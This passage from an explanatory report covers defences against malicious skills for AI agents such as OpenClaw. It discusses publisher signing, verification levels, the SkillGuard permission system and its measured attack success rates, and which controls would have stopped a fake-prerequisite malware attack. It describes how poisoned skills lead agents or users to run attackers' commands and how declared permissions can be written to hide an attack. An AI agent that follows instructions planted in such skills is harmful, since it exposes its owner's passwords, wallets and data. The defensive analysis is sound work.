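ClawHub's screening misses some malicious skills, so researchers have proposed changes that don't depend on recognising an attack. Li and colleagues suggest that registries verify publishers' identities and require them to sign their skills. This would make it harder to imitate another publisher or to return under a new name after a ban. It would work with the existing skill format, but it would put off some honest authors who prefer to stay anonymous.

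A signed skill can still be malicious, which many users may not realize. With Sigstore, a system for signing software, a publisher logs in with an account such as GitHub, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the package. A public log records the signature. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that the signature shows who signed the package but not which registry supplied it. If a registry accepted signatures from any account, hightower6eu could have signed all 354 of its malicious skills.

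A signature also doesn't show that a skill does what its author claims. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes four levels of checking: unverified, declared, tested and formal. At the "declared" level, a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its stated permissions. At the "tested" level, it has also passed a set of simulated attacks. Users can learn more from these levels than from a name alone, but someone has to examine the skill first.

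Declared permissions could limit what a skill does even if nobody had noticed it was malicious. The current format has an optional field called "allowed-tools", but *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that the field lists tools approved in advance, not everything the skill may do. According to OpenClaw's *API and trust*, ClawHub compares a skill's declared requirements with its apparent behaviour. However, the skill format doesn't require an agent to enforce those requirements.

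In *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system that checks every action against the list of permissions that comes with each skill before the agent carries it out. These permissions cover actions such as reading files or sending data to a website. For a command or script, a second AI agent first works out which permissions it needs. The user can allow a sensitive action once, allow it for the session or refuse it.

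The researchers tested 50 skills in Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and Claude Code, with a disguised and an openly harmful version of each attack:

| | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised attacks that succeeded | 53 of 150 (35%) | 31 of 150 (21%) |
| Openly harmful attacks that succeeded | 55 of 150 (37%) | 27 of 150 (18%) |
| Legitimate tasks completed during the disguised attacks | 108 of 124 (87%) | 100 of 124 (81%) |

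The net loss of eight legitimate tasks occurred entirely in Codex CLI. SkillGuard also used about 25% more tokens on average. The test approved every request for a permission on the skill's list, so a careful user might have stopped more of the attacks.

The test favoured SkillGuard in another respect, because the researchers wrote the permission lists from the harmless versions of the skills and then added the attacks. A criminal publishing a new skill would write its permission list and could include whatever the attack needed. Few users would find it odd for a finance skill to request internet access. Enforced permissions are therefore better at protecting an honest skill from tampering than at stopping a dishonest author.

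Updates need review as well. Li and colleagues propose tying the user's approval to a fingerprint of the skill's files, so that any change requires new approval. To avoid constant prompts, the agent could ask only after a substantial change. This check would have exposed the changes to the Paperclip copies, but not the change to AIR's web page, because the page was outside the skill.

### What would have stopped the fake prerequisite?

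The answer depends on whether the user or the agent ran the attackers' command:

| Measure | If the user ran it | If the agent ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing skills that require an outside program | Yes | Yes, if the user read the skill first |
| A list of approved publishers | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed versions | No | No |
| OpenClaw's sandbox with no network access | No | Yes |
| Command approval | No | Only if the user refused |
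| A separate machine for the agent | Only if the user ran the command there | It would have limited the damage |
| A filter on all the computer's traffic | Yes on a Mac, partly on Windows | The same |
| VT-Sentinel | Possibly | Possibly |
| Enforced permissions | No | Only if the attacker had not declared the necessary access |

Several technical controls fail in the first case because they apply only to the agent. Even running the agent on a separate machine may not help, because someone who reads its message on a phone or laptop could install the "missing" program there.

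The traffic filter would have worked better on a Mac than on Windows because the Mac script had to contact the attackers' command server. The Windows archive was on GitHub, which many people would have allowed, but the filter could still have stopped the trojan from sending data to an unapproved address.

VT-Sentinel would have had a reasonable chance of catching the malware on Windows, where antivirus products recognised the unpacked program. On a Mac, the plug-in would have had very little time to catch it, because the script started the malware straight after downloading it.

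Individuals were best protected if they refused to install outside programs and kept the agent off the computer that held their passwords and wallets. Refusing the programs would have prevented most infections, and separating the agent would have reduced the losses if it had installed the malware anyway.

### Is a confined agent still useful?

People install OpenClaw because it can read their messages, use their files and act for them. An agent on an empty machine with no accounts is safe mainly because it can do very little. IMDA acknowledges an "inherent trade-off between safety and helpfulness". Under OpenClaw's strict sample configuration, even the harmless pdf-processing skill could not run its program.

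The measured drawbacks are smaller than this objection suggests. In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), added defences reduced the average share of legitimate tasks completed from 93% to 89% and caused a modest delay. SkillGuard did not lower completion in two of the three agents it was tested on, but reduced it from 98% to 78% in the third. However, these tests used fixed tasks and may miss much of what people value in an assistant that is always on and connected to everything.

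Owners can grant an agent access task by task. IMDA suggests using several agents with narrow roles, such as one for a calendar and another for programming, and letting them act automatically only on low-risk work. The PDF skill needs to read one invoice and doesn't need the network. A YouTube skill doesn't need the user's wallet or saved passwords, which AMOS stole. Moving the agent to another machine and connecting only the accounts it needs would protect the owner's other accounts and data while keeping the agent useful.

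Limiting an agent's access works less well when the task requires broad access. An agent that answers a person's email has to read private messages and send new ones, and a malicious skill could misuse both abilities. The owner can require approval before each message is sent, but that makes the agent less convenient.
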